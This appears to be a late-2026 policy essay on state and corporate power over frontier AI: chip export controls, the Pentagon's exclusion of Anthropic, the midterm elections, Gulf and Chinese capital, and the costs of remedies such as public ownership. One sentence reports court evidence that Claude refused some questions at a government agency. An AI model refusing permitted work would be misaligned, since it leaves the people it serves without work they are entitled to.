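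The US government also decides which foreign companies can buy advanced chips. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would equal about 5 percent of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

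Chinese buyers had the money for the approved chips, but none had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

Export controls can also apply to models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. It probably had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. No investor or supplier is known to have had a comparable effect on who could use a frontier model.

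### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and said that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

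Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

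Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first of the two laws requires a bad motive, which the California judge did not find in Anthropic. The appeals court held that the second law requires only a reasonable concern about risk. It accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malicious intent.

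In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the cases to create risks for contractors that use Claude.

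The Pentagon originally wanted Claude without the two exceptions and has not obtained it. Its contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4 percent of the company's annualised revenue in February. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic still raised more than $100 billion from investors during the dispute. A government that acts only as a customer has limited power over a company with many other customers.

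The Pentagon had other suppliers too, and by May it had agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. If only one company had been able to supply frontier AI, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to stop buying from it. Fewer developers would be easier to regulate, but each would have more bargaining power when a government needs to buy from it.

Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued developers will avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion. Their argument matters to anyone who wants governments to restrain AI companies, because in this case the company wanted the restriction and the government wanted it removed.

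### Investigations, emergency powers and public stakes

In September 2026 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The commission can demand internal documents during an investigation, but opening one does not in itself prohibit a company from doing anything. An investigation can lead to a settlement with binding conditions, but competition and consumer cases often take years.

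Emergency powers work faster. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first. In February Anthropic said that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to force the company to remove Claude's safeguards. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead, so no court has decided whether the act allows the government to do this. Courts have limited emergency powers before. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

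A government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants into shares. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a claim on profits but little control. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would also share the income from AI without determining who runs the companies.

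Informal pressure may matter as much as any of these powers. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over a relationship that had raised national security concerns. Lau and colleagues report that the board said on 17 November it did not intend to bring him back. The board reversed that decision within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Trump had no vote at Nvidia, but his administration decides where the company may sell its chips.

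### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they can demand documents, call executives to testify, negotiate over spending and block presidential nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

Passing new laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need Republican support. Some Republicans may provide it, since both parties' leaders in the House support tighter controls on chip exports. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting her FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws would stay in force and developers would have to submit to audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author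 has not yet agreed to the changes.

States may act sooner. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans and now have full control of six more states. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on voters' unease about the many data centres developers are building there, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

The elections are also evidence about what money can buy in politics. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk spent over $445 million, including $205 million on a Texas Senate race that his candidate lost. His total was about 0.6 percent of what SpaceX raised in its basic share offering, so he could easily have spent more.

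Groups focused on AI did better, but they were on opposite sides. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Many of those were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence.

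### How companies limit what governments do

Companies have had more success with narrower requests that few voters follow. Huang's lobbying, for example, helped change export policy in 2025. The election results are evidence against the strongest form of Vincent and colleagues' argument about AI companies' political influence, though winning an election doesn't guarantee that a law will be passed and enforced.

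Governments also rely on the companies for systems and expertise. Anthropic says it was the first company to put frontier AI on classified American networks. Adevărul relays a report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The 17 former officials point out that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has advanced cyber capabilities, after excluding the company.

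The most prominent federal agreement on AI safety is voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it might still worry about losing the president's goodwill.

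The fourth premise is therefore false about what governments can do, at least in the largest economies, though it is closer to the truth about ordinary decisions. No government chooses which models an American laboratory trains, and in December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers about incidents in the summer. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants Congress to give the government authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. To stop such a release now, American officials would have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as export controls.

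### Where the state is also the investor

In China, the Communist Party can overrule private investors much more directly. In November 2020, regulators stopped the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. By contrast, Amazon's much larger stake in Anthropic gives it no general voting rights.

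The Chinese state also provides capital. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Private money still matters, and the AI laboratory DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. But private owners cannot expect to win a serious dispute with the party. If China developed transformative AI first, the fourth premise would fail there even if a private company had paid for everything.

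Gulf investors differ from ordinary shareholders because they have close ties to their governments. The chairman of the Emirati fund MGX, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. An Emirati fund without voting rights in an AI laboratory could still gain influence if the state offered the laboratory land, electricity and permits for data centres.

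The United States can limit what Gulf money buys. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies could pay for the chips but still needed permission to buy them. If a supplier outside American control began selling the most advanced chips, Gulf capital would be worth much more.

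### What the remedies would cost

People who worry about concentrated control have proposed several remedies. The costs below are rough estimates based on an illustrative price of $2 an hour for a chip like the H100.

| Remedy | Illustrative version | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | The research network that a US government task force proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years |
| International laboratory | A project with OpenAI's expected computing budget for 2026 | $50 billion a year |
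| Mandatory access | Five percent of the computing used by the five leading developers, reserved for outsiders | $5.4 billion a year |
| Structural separation | An independent Google DeepMind that rents its present computing | $35 billion a year, paid by the new company |
| Public ownership | Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic at their autumn valuations | About $1.4 trillion, once |

The main objection to public computing is that it would be too small. The American proposal's annual cost would be less than 1 percent of OpenAI's computing bill, and most of the money for hardware would go to the same chip makers. Marciniak wants public research capacity so that universities can test companies' claims without depending on those companies. A few billion dollars could pay for a lot of this testing, but not for a rival to the leading models.

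An international laboratory with that budget would cost about 30 times as much per year as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Twenty countries could share the cost for $2.5 billion each a year, which large economies could afford. It would be harder for governments that disagree about surveillance and weapons to agree on who decides what the laboratory trains and who may use the results. If the laboratory succeeded, one organisation would still control the most capable AI.

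Mandatory access would require companies to let competitors or researchers use their chips or models on fair terms. This would cost the public little, but regulators would have to judge what is fair and safe. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A rule that forced wider access could have helped attackers as well as competitors.

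Vincent and colleagues propose a different source of bargaining power. Journalists, researchers and other people who produce information would negotiate together over its use in AI. They would negotiate what the models may do as well as payment. Governments would mainly have to confirm that this does not break competition law. But developers have already collected huge amounts of text, so refusing to supply more may not stop them.

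Structural separation would stop a company from owning both a laboratory and the cloud service that its competitors rent. It would remove Google's reason to favour its own researchers over Anthropic's. But a separate Google DeepMind would lose Google's advertising income, and would need about $35 billion a year from customers or investors just to keep its current computing capacity. Courts are also cautious about breaking companies up. In September 2025 an American judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had found that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

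Public ownership is the most expensive remedy, and buying shares might not give a government control. At Anthropic, even a government that owned most of the stock would need the founders and the trust to agree. A government could instead pass a law replacing the company's voting rules, but it might then have to compensate the owners.

A government that owned the leading laboratories would also regulate them, buy from them and command the armed forces that use their models. If it wanted a safeguard removed, as the Pentagon did in February, there would be no independent company to refuse.
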